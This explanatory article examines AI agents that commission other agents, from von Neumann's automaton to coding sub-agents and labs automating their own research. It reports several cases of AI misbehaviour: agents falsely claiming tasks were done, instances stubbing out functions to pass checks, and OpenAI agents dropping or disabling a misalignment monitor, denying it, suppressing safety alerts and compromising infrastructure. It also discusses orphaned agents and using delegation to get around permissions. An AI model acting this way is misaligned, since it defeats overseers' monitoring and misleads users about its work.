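# AI systems that commission other AI systems to build agents

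## What it means for one machine to commission another

One AI system commissions another when it causes that system to create a new agent. The first system can do this by sending an order, handing over a specification, or supplying resources such as money or computing time. The new agent may be a software process that runs for a few minutes, a newly trained model, or a robot. A modest example is a coding assistant that starts a helper to run some tests. Some forecasts go much further and describe an economy in which machines order machines from other machines.

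The idea of machines making machines is older than the electronic computer. The English novelist Samuel Butler speculated about it in 1872, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out its logic in the late 1940s. Their work remains useful because each separated things that people still conflate when they say that a machine built a machine.

### Agents, models, instances and harnesses

An agent is an AI system that plans, acts through tools or a body, observes the result and repeats. This cycle is called the agentic loop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) do not count a system without the loop as an agent. Most new agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and returns text. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, hold what it has learned,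 but they do nothing on their own. The harness is the software that turns the model's outputs into actions, such as running a command or making a payment, and feeds the results back. Reid and colleagues use a separate word, scaffold, for software that adds tools or memory, but "harness" can cover both.

An instance is one running copy of a model. Many instances can share the same weights while each works from its own context, the material available to it at that moment. A thousand instances of one model, each in a harness, are therefore a thousand agents but still one model, a distinction that matters when counting a population. An agent doesn't need a language model at all. Self-driving cars and chess engines also run an agentic loop, as Reid and colleagues point out, so a robot running quite different software can be a commissioned agent too.

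Verbs like "plan" and "order" usually describe people, so their meaning needs care when applied to machines. Reid and colleagues say that an agent "plans" when it produces outputs that we would associate with planning if they came from a person. "Order" can be used in the same limited sense. A machine orders another agent when it sends a message that starts the process of building one, and we can say this without settling whether the machine wants anything.

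### The four roles

Suppose a person asks a coding agent to repair a shop's website. The agent splits the job, writes an instruction for a helper that will test the payment page, and calls a function in its harness that starts a new instance with that instruction. The person is the principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. The coding agent is the commissioner, the harness is the builder, and the helper is the commissioned agent. The helper is also a sub-agent because it does part of the task of the agent that launched it. If the coding agent crashes and the helper keeps running with nobody tracking it, the helper becomes an orphaned agent.

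The builder in this story is very simple software. A builder need not be clever, or even be an agent. The principal may be several steps away, at the far end of a delegation chain, which is the sequence of grants of authority that runs from a person through one or more agents.

Four neighbouring activities look similar.

- Copying oneself. An agent that puts its own weights on a second computer and starts them there has reproduced, but no other system took an order. If it pays a hosting service whose software starts the copy, there is now a separate builder, and the act is copying and commissioning at once.
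- Modifying oneself. An agent that rewrites its own instructions or retrains its own weights leaves one agent where there was one before. If the old version goes on running beside the new one, there are two, and somebody or something made the extra one.
- Handing a task to an agent that already exists. This is delegation, and the population stays the same size. In practice it can be hard to tell from commissioning, since a service may start a fresh instance for every request it receives, and the sender of the request may not know whether that happened.
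- Designing something that nobody builds. A complete plan for a robot in a drawer is a specification without a builder.

### Four examples at the edge

In harder cases, a rough test of whether a system commissioned a new agent is whether the agent would have appeared without that system. The test isn't enough by itself, because the agent wouldn't have appeared without electricity either. One also has to ask what the system decided: whether to build an agent, when to build it, or what to build.

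When a scheduled script starts a help-desk chatbot every morning at seven, the commissioner is the person who, months ago, fixed the hour, the model and the instructions. The script carries out that order each day regardless of what happened the day before. A loose reading of the definition would include this case because one artificial system sets another running. The chatbot also may not be an agent, since one that only answers questions and never acts through tools does not qualify.

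A harder case is a program that watches a queue and starts one more support agent whenever fifty customers are waiting. The program observes, acts and repeats, and Reid and colleagues list rule-based automation among the systems with an agentic loop. But it determines only how many agents run and when. This is probably commissioning in the most minimal sense, and concerns about the result are best raised with the person who wrote the rule.

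If an AI system in a warehouse recommends buying two more delivery robots and a manager approves and orders them, the manager has commissioned the robots, even though the machine wrote the specification. If the AI system sends the purchase order itself after the manager approves, it becomes the commissioner, acting on a specific permission. Harnesses often allow for this arrangement. Reid and colleagues describe approval checkpoints at which an agent pauses for a human decision. A manager who reads the requests and refuses some of them is making that decision. If she has clicked yes four hundred times in a row, she still holds the authority, but her approval no longer explains why the robots were ordered.

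In the third example an AI system designs a small wheeled robot, orders the parts and pays a person to put it together. By the letter of the definition this falls outside, because the builder is human. It would be silly to leave it there. The person supplied a pair of hands, while the design, the money and the decision to build came from the machine. The sensible course is to count it as commissioning with a human in the builder's place and to keep that fact on the record, because it changes what can go wrong. A person can ask what the thing is for, and can walk away. A harness starts whatever process the call names. (If the device is a lamp, there is no agent and the question lapses.)

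When one model writes ten thousand worked examples and a laboratory trains a second model on them, the examples are part of the means of building the second model. They are also part of its specification, because they shape what it will do. But the first model did not commission the second, because the laboratory had already decided on the training and could have used other data. The second model is also only a set of weights, not yet an agent, though someone may later run it in a harness. If an agent instead writes the same examples partway through a job, starts the training on rented computers and uses the resulting model as a helper, that is commissioning, because the agent's order started the training.

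### Who made it, who specified it, who authorised it

Suppose the little wheeled robot rolls into a neighbour's greenhouse, and the neighbour asks who is responsible. The assembler made the robot, the AI system specified it, and whoever gave the AI system a budget and permission to spend it on robots authorised it. If that permission never covered robots, nobody authorised it. These answers are compatible, so people can't settle whether "an AI built a robot" until they say whether they mean made, specified or authorised.

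Making is the physical or computational work, such as turning screws, running a training job or starting a process. Specifying is deciding what the new agent will be, and several parties can share it. When a coding agent launches a sub-agent, it writes the task instruction, perhaps a paragraph long, but the laboratory that trained the underlying model has already determined nearly everything else about how the sub-agent will behave. Saying that a model "designed" another agent can therefore be badly misleading, even if it is accurate for the instruction.

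Authorisation is a permission that has to come from someone entitled to give it, whereas making and specifying are causes that good enough logs would reveal. The permission can be specific, as with the manager and the two delivery robots, or standing, as when a person gives an agent a budget and a tool for launching helpers without approving each one. A machine can make and specify an agent that no one authorised. Reid and colleagues want organisations to guard against failures that include populations of agents that replicate, or that gain collective abilities "no Principal sanctioned". They also list attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation among the governance practices that come under most strain once agents interact.

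A lineage records which system created which, and from what specification. It does not show whether anyone authorised the creation unless someone also records the grant of authority.

### Von Neumann's automaton

The cleanest account of how making and specifying fit together comes from a machine that nobody had built. Von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, began from a puzzle. Anyone who looks at machine tools will think it obvious that a maker must be more complicated than its product, since to make B a machine A needs a full description of B and, on top of that, rules for carrying the description out. Anyone who looks at living things will think the opposite obvious, since organisms produce organisms as complicated as themselves and, over evolutionary time, more so. (The text goes back to lectures of December 1949 at the University of Illinois. The recording is lost,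 and Arthur Burks, who edited the book after von Neumann's death, warned that he had reworked the typescript heavily, so the wording is not always von Neumann's.)

Von Neumann's setting is a large container in which simple parts float in unlimited supply. Burks recovered eight kinds of part from notes on earlier talks: four that handle signals, a rigid girder, an organ that welds parts together, one that cuts them apart, and a muscle that contracts. Von Neumann stressed that the choice of parts is a matter of judgement. If the parts are as capable as whole organisms, the problem disappears by definition, and if they are single atoms, it becomes lost in the details of physics.

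Any machine X that one can assemble from such parts has a description, φ(X). Physically this is a chain of girders in which a side piece stands for one and a missing side piece for zero. Three devices then do the work:

- The constructor, A, takes φ(X) and builds X from the floating parts, using up the chain as it goes.
- The copier, B, takes any chain and turns it into two identical chains.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order, ties the results together and cuts them loose.

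A run goes like this. C starts B, which makes two copies of φ(X). C starts A, which builds X and destroys one copy in doing so. C then ties the remaining copy to X and releases the pair:

(A + B + C) + φ(X) → X + φ(X)

X can be anything, including A + B + C itself. If the machine is given its own description, it reproduces by building another A + B + C with that description attached. No single device can do this alone. The constructor, given its own description, would build a second constructor that has no description to work from.

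Von Neumann's design depends on using the description, φ, twice. The constructor follows it as a list of instructions, and the copier then duplicates it as a string of ones and zeros, without interpreting it. φ covers only A, B and C, and leaves out the description that the offspring carries, because a description that contained itself in full would have to contain another inside that one, and so on without end. Copying the finished machine directly would be much harder than copying φ, because the machine's parts connect in every direction, while φ is a chain with a beginning and an end.

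This is not circular, because A, B and C are fully designed before anyone chooses X. Von Neumann's earlier paper, *General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1948), reverses the steps, with construction before copying, and the logic still holds. He compared the instruction there to a gene and the copier's work to the duplication of genetic material, though he added that a natural gene probably holds only general cues, not a complete plan.

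Burks tracked the copies of the description in the 1949 version. With two copies, one goes into the construction and the other goes to the offspring, so the parent has none left and can never build again. If the copier makes just one more, parent and offspring both end up complete. The reproduction number, the average number of working successors that one agent launches before it stops, is exactly one in the two-copy design. After ten rounds, only one machine can still build, and ten others cannot. In the three-copy design, every machine can keep building, so there are 1,024 of them after ten rounds, as long as parts last.

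For commissioning, though, the constructor's universality matters more. Nothing in A refers to A itself, so given φ(X) for any other machine X that the parts allow, it builds X instead. Von Neumann took the idea from the logician Alan Turing, whose universal computer imitates any other computer when given its description. Von Neumann also considered adding any device D. A machine that starts with the description of A + B + C + D will produce offspring that carry D and pass it on. A random change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the next generation sterile, but a change to the description of D produces a working machine with a modified D, which its descendants inherit. This mattered to him because he wanted more than duplication. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the mid-century designs, describes self-reproduction as his means of creating complex automata that could solve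 real problems.

A + B + C is a builder, and whoever supplies the chain specifies the product. The builder copies itself when it works from its own description, and it is commissioned when a second machine gives it the description of a third. The builder is physically identical in both cases, so inspecting it will not reveal what it is going to build or for whom. The model does not include authorisation.

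Von Neumann answered the puzzle about complexity by proposing a threshold. Below some minimum size, machines can only make machines simpler than themselves, so each generation degenerates. Above it, a machine can make others as complex as itself or more so, and the process "can become explosive". The automaton supports part of this, because it makes a machine as complex as itself, but the rest is conjecture. By complexity, or "complication", he meant the difficulty of what an object can do, and he said he could not yet define or measure it. Using the number of parts as the crudest measure, he guessed that the minimum lay "in the millions", but he admitted that he had no good estimate, and his guess can't be used to derive a figure for present-day AI.

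He also postponed the question of fuel and assumed that the parts would float in. A real production system needs a source of both, and engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its parts, energy and labour that it can supply itself.

### Butler's clover

People are the most obvious outside help. If they dig the ore and tighten the bolts, it may seem wrong to say that machines reproduce. Butler answered this objection some three generations before von Neumann, in a mock treatise within his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). The treatise, *The Book of the Machines*, calls for the machines to be destroyed before they overtake mankind. It grants that machines seem to have no reproductive system but promises to show that the absence is "only apparent".

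The argument comes in the next chapter, *The Machines—Continued*. The writer answers the objection that it is man who makes machines produce other machines by pointing to red clover, which the humble bee (the bumblebee) "must aid and abet" before it can reproduce. Nobody concludes from this that clover lacks a reproductive system, and the writer counts the bee as "a part of the reproductive system of the clover". Butler's phrase for such third parties is "a class of agents utterly foreign to themselves".

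The comparison with bees and clover works well as an argument about where to draw a boundary. It shows that machines can still be said to reproduce when a person takes part, and it supports counting the hired assembler as one link in a longer process. But people, unlike bees, can learn what they are helping to reproduce and stop. The treatise offers a partial reply, that man will carry on because he believes his interest lies in breeding better machines, but this is a satirist's prediction about human behaviour.

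Butler's other observation fits present-day AI better than von Neumann's self-contained automaton does. Butler conceded that no steam engine was ever made entirely by other steam engines. He described each part as having its own special breeders and assembly as a separate department, and so called a complicated machine "a city or society". He also suggested that some classes of machine might reproduce while the rest do other work, as among ants. Similarly, an AI agent's weights, harness and server can come from three different companies, and the order to combine them can come from yet another source.

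Six cases cover the range from ordinary practice to forecast.

| Case | What comes into being | Who or what gives the order |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents that launch sub-agents | A new running instance with its own instruction | The coding agent, within a task that a person set |
| Laboratory models that help to build their successors | A newly trained model | People at the laboratory, while models do part of the work |
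| Programs that pay for their own offspring | Another program on rented computers | The parent program, where it holds the money and the access |
| A large group of agents that organised itself | An organisation among running agents, plus any agents they launch | Members of the group, with no single commissioner |
| Factories where robots help to build robots | Robots and parts of robots | The people who run the factory |
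| Scenarios of a machine economy | Software, robots and the factories that make them | Machines, by the assumption of the scenario |

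## Coding agents that launch sub-agents

Commissioning is now a routine feature of programmers' tools. A coding agent reads, writes and runs software for a person, and some harnesses around these agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, let the agent start sub-agents. The person usually knows about this and pays for it. Technical papers tend to call the launching agent the "orchestrator", which means the same as "lead agent".

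### One launch, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to rename a field, `customer_id`, throughout a company's software, and adds, "Leave the billing folder alone, the auditors are working from it until Friday." The lead agent finds three folders that need changes: the website, the phone app and the reports. It launches three sub-agents instead of working through the folders in turn.

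A bad division of the work is hard to repair later. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a pipeline in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. If the lead agent doesn't notice that the reports borrow code from the billing folder, the sub-agents will struggle to correct the mistake because each one sees only its own part of the job.

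Next, the lead agent writes an order for each sub-agent. According to *SwarmBench* (2026), which examines how well language models do this, an order can specify a role, the underlying model, the tools, and the context the new agent starts with. The lead agent decides all of this while the job is running, whereas in older designs a programmer fixes the set of agents beforehand. In the formal description, launching a sub-agent is one of the actions the lead agent can choose at each step.

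To launch a sub-agent, the model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names the launch function and includes the instructions. The harness, the software that runs the agent, checks the call against any limits in its settings and starts a new instance with the instructions at the top of a nearly empty context. It also connects the tools and supplies credentials, the passwords or digital keys that give a program access to files and services. The sub-agent then runs its own loop of editing and testing while the lead agent waits or does other work. Several sub-agents can run at once.

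When a sub-agent finishes, it writes a closing message, which the harness adds to the lead agent's context before ending the sub-agent's instance. The edited files remain, and so does a log if the harness keeps one. If the closing message leaves out dead ends and doubtful guesses, the lead agent doesn't see them and has only a claim that the work is done. Such claims can be wrong. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues), a field study of agents running in a live laboratory environment, describes several cases in which an agent reported a task as complete while the state of the system contradicted the report.

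### What a sub-agent inherits and what it loses

A sub-agent often runs on the same weights as the agent that launched it, and so has the same knowledge and blind spots, but the two can also run on different models. *SwarmResearch* (2026), which sets groups of coding agents to work on open-ended optimisation problems, includes an experiment with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the lead agent and MiniMax-M2.5, another developer's model, as the sub-agents. In this experiment, the lead agent could choose which earlier solution a sub-agent should start from, but it could not write instructions or contribute ideas. The people who wrote the harness had specified the rest. MiniMax-M2.5 struggled as lead agent even with so little to decide, so choosing a starting point for a new agent seems to take some skill of its own.

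The simplest way to give a sub-agent credentials is to hand over the lead agent's own. The sub-agent working on the reports can then reach everything the lead agent can, including the billing folder, unless the harness narrows its permissions (attenuation, covered in a later section). Reid and colleagues also describe how an agent can get around a missing permission by launching another agent that has it and delegating the job. This works only if the harness gives new agents permissions that the launching agent lacks.

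Most of what gets lost is context. In the renaming job, the coding agent might tell the third sub-agent, "Rename `customer_id` in the reports folder. Do not edit the billing folder." This order includes the prohibition but not the reason for it. If the sub-agent finds that the reports use a file from the billing folder, it could copy the file, edit the copy and point the reports at it. That would follow the order, but the auditors would then be checking code that no longer produces the company's reports. A sub-agent that had the programmer's full message might ask before making the change.

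Reid and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a travel booking. A contractor asks an office assistant for flights to a conference in Sydney, and the assistant passes a booking agent a summary that is accurate but leaves out details. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. Reid and colleagues propose a structured handoff, in which the booking agent receives a form and must request the details for any empty fields before it continues. This works well for airports and cabin classes, but a form only has the fields its designer thought of, and few designers would include one for auditors. Sending the user's whole message to every sub-agent would have saved the billing folder, but each sub-agent would have had more text to process.

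### The Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is an unusually detailed account of sub-agents working on a large scale. Jarred Sumner describes how he moved Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, to Rust from Zig, the language he had written it in. In Zig, programmers must release memory by hand, and Bun suffered from leaks and crashes where its code released memory twice, too early or never. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. The job covered 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and took 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5, so he is describing his own employer's product.

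He ran about 50 dynamic workflows in Claude Code. Each looped through a list, starting Claude instances to work on each item, until the list was empty. In a typical round, one instance wrote code, two reviewed it, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 instances each, or about 64 in all.

Sumner showed the reviewers only the changed lines, with none of the writer's reasoning, and told them to assume the code was wrong. He did this because he found that an instance that had written code tended to accept it, much as a human author might. The narrow context that causes trouble in a handoff was useful here. One reviewer caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice.

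| Matter | What Sumner decided or did | What the Claude instances decided or did |
|---|---|---|
| The project | Chose to rewrite Bun, and chose Rust | Nothing |
| The method | Chose to convert everything at once and keep the structure of the old code | Nothing |
| The translation rules | Talked them through with Claude for about three hours and read the result | Wrote the guide, then proposed and reviewed how long each piece of data should stay in memory |
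| The number and roles of instances | Set one writer and at least two reviewers, and divided the work into four groups of 16 | Wrote and edited the loops at his request |
| The code | Read outputs and had the loops changed when they went wrong | Wrote, reviewed and corrected the code |
| Acceptance | Checked that the tests were really running, then merged the code | Fixed failures until every test passed |

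Sumner tried the workflow on three files before running it on all 1,448. About two minutes into the full run, instances sharing a folder began to issue commands that set aside or wiped one another's unfinished work, so he had Claude rewrite the workflow to forbid those commands. Later, when the task was to get every part to compile, instances replaced the failing functions with empty stand-ins. He added a rule against this to the reviewers' instructions, and the practice stopped within hours. Some of Bun's tests start around 10,000 processes or write gigabytes to disk. Sumner wrote that these "needed stronger isolation than 'please'", so he capped memory and processor use through the operating system. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

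The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the time taken for the first complete draft at about two days. None of the draft worked. After Claude resolved circular dependencies in the code, the compiler listed about 16,000 errors. Most of the 11 days went to fixing these errors and working on the tests.

Sumner, Claude and the workflows shared the role of commissioner in this project. The workflows started instances by rule, somewhat like the program in the previous section that adds a support agent whenever the queue is long. Claude wrote the rule, but at Sumner's request and following his pattern. The instance that converted the nine-hundredth file existed mainly because a person had decided that every file would get one. The machine's share of the decision was therefore small, but this still counts as commissioning because software written by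 one AI system ordered new instances and gave each its task.

The best evidence that the port succeeded is its test results. Sumner reports that 60,624 tests passed on Linux, with none skipped or deleted. Bun's developers had written the tests in a third language, TypeScript, before the port, so the same tests could check both versions. The reviews are weaker evidence than one would expect from their number. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Bun's writers and reviewers were all instances of Claude, so their errors probably overlap at least as much. Sumner was confident enough to merge the code but not yet to release it.

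He puts the cost at around $165,000 at Anthropic's listed prices and guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic says its developers, working individually, used the same kind of workflow to move ten code packages to new languages within a month. This is also the vendor's own account, but it suggests the method works on more than Bun.

### Training a model to launch sub-agents

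Sumner chose the number of reviewers himself, but a developer can use reinforcement learning to train a model to make such choices. The developer makes launching sub-agents one of the model's possible actions and gives it a large number of tasks. On some attempts the model launches no sub-agents, and on others it launches five or fifty. A program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights so that the choices that led to high scores gradually become more likely. The developer doesn't have to write a rule for how many sub-agents a task such as a long report needs.

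The Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model in this way and calls the method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), which grades the public evidence on such systems, gives Moonshot's reported limits as 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. Of the industrial systems the paper examined, K2.5 was the only one whose developer had publicly disclosed training the lead agent by reinforcement learning. The paper grades Moonshot's technical report as strong evidence, but adds that the report omits too much about the data and training procedure for outsiders to reproduce the result.

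Moonshot's product material lists higher limits of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for the later K2.6. The same review uses these figures only as evidence of what the product can run, not of how the model was trained. It makes the same distinction for Claude Code, because Anthropic's documentation shows that the agent can launch sub-agents but doesn't show that Anthropic trained it to judge when to do so.

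A little arithmetic shows what the model has to learn. Suppose a job takes one agent 60 minutes and divides evenly, and the lead agent spends one minute on each sub-agent, writing its order and reading its result. With n sub-agents working in parallel, the total time in minutes is

T(n) = 60/n + n

For a hypothetical job that divides evenly, one sub-agent takes 61 minutes and eight take 15.5, the shortest possible time. Sixty take 61 minutes again, because the lead agent spends an hour coordinating them. Real jobs divide less evenly, and the best number of sub-agents varies from job to job, which is a good reason to train the lead agent to choose the number instead of fixing it in the harness.

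The developer's scoring rule determines how many sub-agents the model learns to launch, even if the developer never sets a number. If only correctness counts, a correct answer scores the same whether the model used sixty sub-agents or eight. A penalty for time pushes the model towards eight, and a further penalty for computing pushes it lower, since every sub-agent has to read the background material again. If the developer rewards parallel work for its own sake, the model may learn to launch sub-agents that contribute nothing. Whatever the model learns, the harness controls which agents can launch others. If only the lead agent has the launch function, there is just one generation of sub-agents, however many the lead agent starts.

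### Sub-agents that outlive the job

In the renaming example, suppose the programmer spots a mistake, stops the lead agent and restores the old files. If the sub-agents run inside the same process as the lead agent, they stop too. If the harness started them as separate processes or on rented machines, they may keep running with valid credentials and rename the field again in the restored files. The only list of running sub-agents may have been in the lead agent's context, which no longer exists.

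Reid and colleagues discuss such orphaned agents under the heading "Unauthorised sub-agent instances". The heading is slightly misleading, because the launch may have been authorised even though no one approved the agent's continued running. They trace the failure to gaps in how an organisation identifies its agents and manages them from launch to shutdown. Their first remedy, covered in a later section, is for a lead agent's shutdown to stop its sub-agents too. They describe orphaned agents as a possible failure, and do not cite an incident or say how often it happens.

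Field evidence about agents that fail to stop is easier to find. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, describes six agents that ran around the clock on their own virtual machines in February 2026 while twenty researchers tried to break them. One agent, told to check email and respond when appropriate, answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had specified when it should stop. Its owner could see what was happening and change the instruction, so the agent was not an orphan. The study also reports uncontrolled resource consumption. The agents rarely scheduled further work unless their owners told them to, which is weak evidence that agents of this kind would rarely set up long-running jobs unprompted, at least with the models of early 2026.

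### Safeguards that drop out of the order

Two incidents at OpenAI show that a safeguard can disappear the same way the programmer's remark about the auditors did. OpenAI disclosed them on October 20, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. Both involved a misalignment monitor, which is software that checks for AI systems acting against the wishes of the people they work for. The incidents were far less serious than the July attack on Hugging Face, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents took part.

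In the October 6 incident, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was copying code from an existing example. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. The Astra agent handed the job to a sub-agent with a softer requirement, that monitoring should be "as appropriate" to the example. Both agents then treated this as permission to leave the monitor out. When the user asked the agent directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

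Three days earlier, a researcher had told an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol not to post messages in Slack, a workplace chat service, while it gathered material there. The agent first concluded, correctly, that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts. Its sub-agent agreed and warned against silencing them. The lead agent then reversed itself and ordered the sub-agent to suppress the alerts, and the sub-agent did so.

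OpenAI says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation. It is testing whether the models fail to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade it. The handoff explains part of the Astra incident, since the monitoring requirement weakened when one agent wrote an order for another. It doesn't explain the false answer to the user, because by then both agents had treated the monitor as optional.

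OpenAI also reported several cases in which an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring switched off, so the company could still watch the agent but not what it had started. It is unclear whether any of these deployments were themselves agents. OpenAI calls them "workloads", and the syndicated report that NDTV carried calls them "software". Some of them probably ran a model, since a misalignment monitor would be of little use in a program without one, but running a model would not by itself make them agents.

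## Laboratory models that help to build their successors

A sub-agent can start within seconds because a laboratory has already trained the model it runs on. Training a new model takes far more work, and people still decide when to start. But the companies with the most capable models now use them at nearly every step of making the next ones. At its extreme, this trend would be recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that it has not reached that point yet and that reaching it is not inevitable.

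### From research question to release

People still choose most of the research questions. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work for *Research acceleration* (2026), and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction.

Anthropic has tested whether its models could take on more of this. Its staff found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude that knew how the session ended then compared the model's answer with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Since the researchers had chosen badly in every case, this doesn't show that the model has better judgement than they do. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move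 was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

Agents can do much of the research once someone has chosen the question. In another Anthropic project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

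Agents have made the most progress in writing code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers lines that reached production and the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. An engineer typically supplies the goal and Claude works out the method. Claude also reviews proposed changes before they merge.

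Models can also write, grade and filter the training data, but people order the dataset.

Agents also troubleshoot training runs. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude took about two hours to find the debugging setting that caused the crashes, work that would normally take two or three days. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours for researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

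People still start and stop the runs. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service under tighter restrictions. In August it further restricted work on its Astra model. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

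Models also do some of the evaluation. At Anthropic, a Claude model judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. By its judgments, the success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. OpenAI says that people still judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

### How the laboratories measure the machine's share

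Lines of code measure little of the job beyond writing code, so Anthropic introduced a broader measure in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates kinds of research and development work on a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Raj's *AI is now building AI* defines the levels that matter most here. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

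By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. The scale's definition of leading requires a human prompt, so a person prompted every task that Claude led.

The method also affects how reliable the number is. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the level. Ratings from people outside the company would be more persuasive. The scale may also account for part of the steep rise. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all to AL4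 together.

"Supervises" can also mean that people check very little of the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Monitoring software checked every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for automated review, and about 50 a week went to a person. Those 50 don't include any transcripts read by the engineers who gave the prompts, who may have read many or almost none.

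In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been below the human total. This figure counts all running time, including time spent on dead ends.

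Of the tasks that OpenAI's intern completed successfully, over half of those that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This is compatible with the definition, which includes human direction, but it means that the intern often can't finish a day's work without someone stepping in. OpenAI could only score tasks whose outcome it could establish, so the success rate on vaguer work is unknown.

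### How much faster the work goes

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, but the failure fits the laboratories' own accounts, in which agents are much better at carrying out a plan than at judging whether the plan or the result is good.

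This weakness limits how far faster coding can speed up a whole laboratory. By Anthropic's count, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company itself considers this almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. Even a real eightfold gain would shrink once it reached the rest of the organisation. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speed-up when a share p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest does not change:

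speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half of the work went eight times as fast, the whole would go only 1.78 times as fast, and even if that half took no time at all, the overall speed would only double. Anthropic says it has already run into this limit, because human review of code has become a bottleneck.

Direct estimates of how much AI has accelerated work at Anthropic have been rising. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report released with the model in September 2026, found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives that card's estimate as at least 1.5 times. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put the acceleration at 1.7 times.

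The newest figure comes from METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff from August 12 to October 29, and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the numbers. Anthropic's own index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

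METR's result and the Opus 5.5 card can both be right, though they seem to conflict. The pace rose from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, and AI accounted for 80% of that 0.9 increase, or 0.72. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is less than double. However, the range of uncertainty includes a doubling from AI alone, and METR's figure includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

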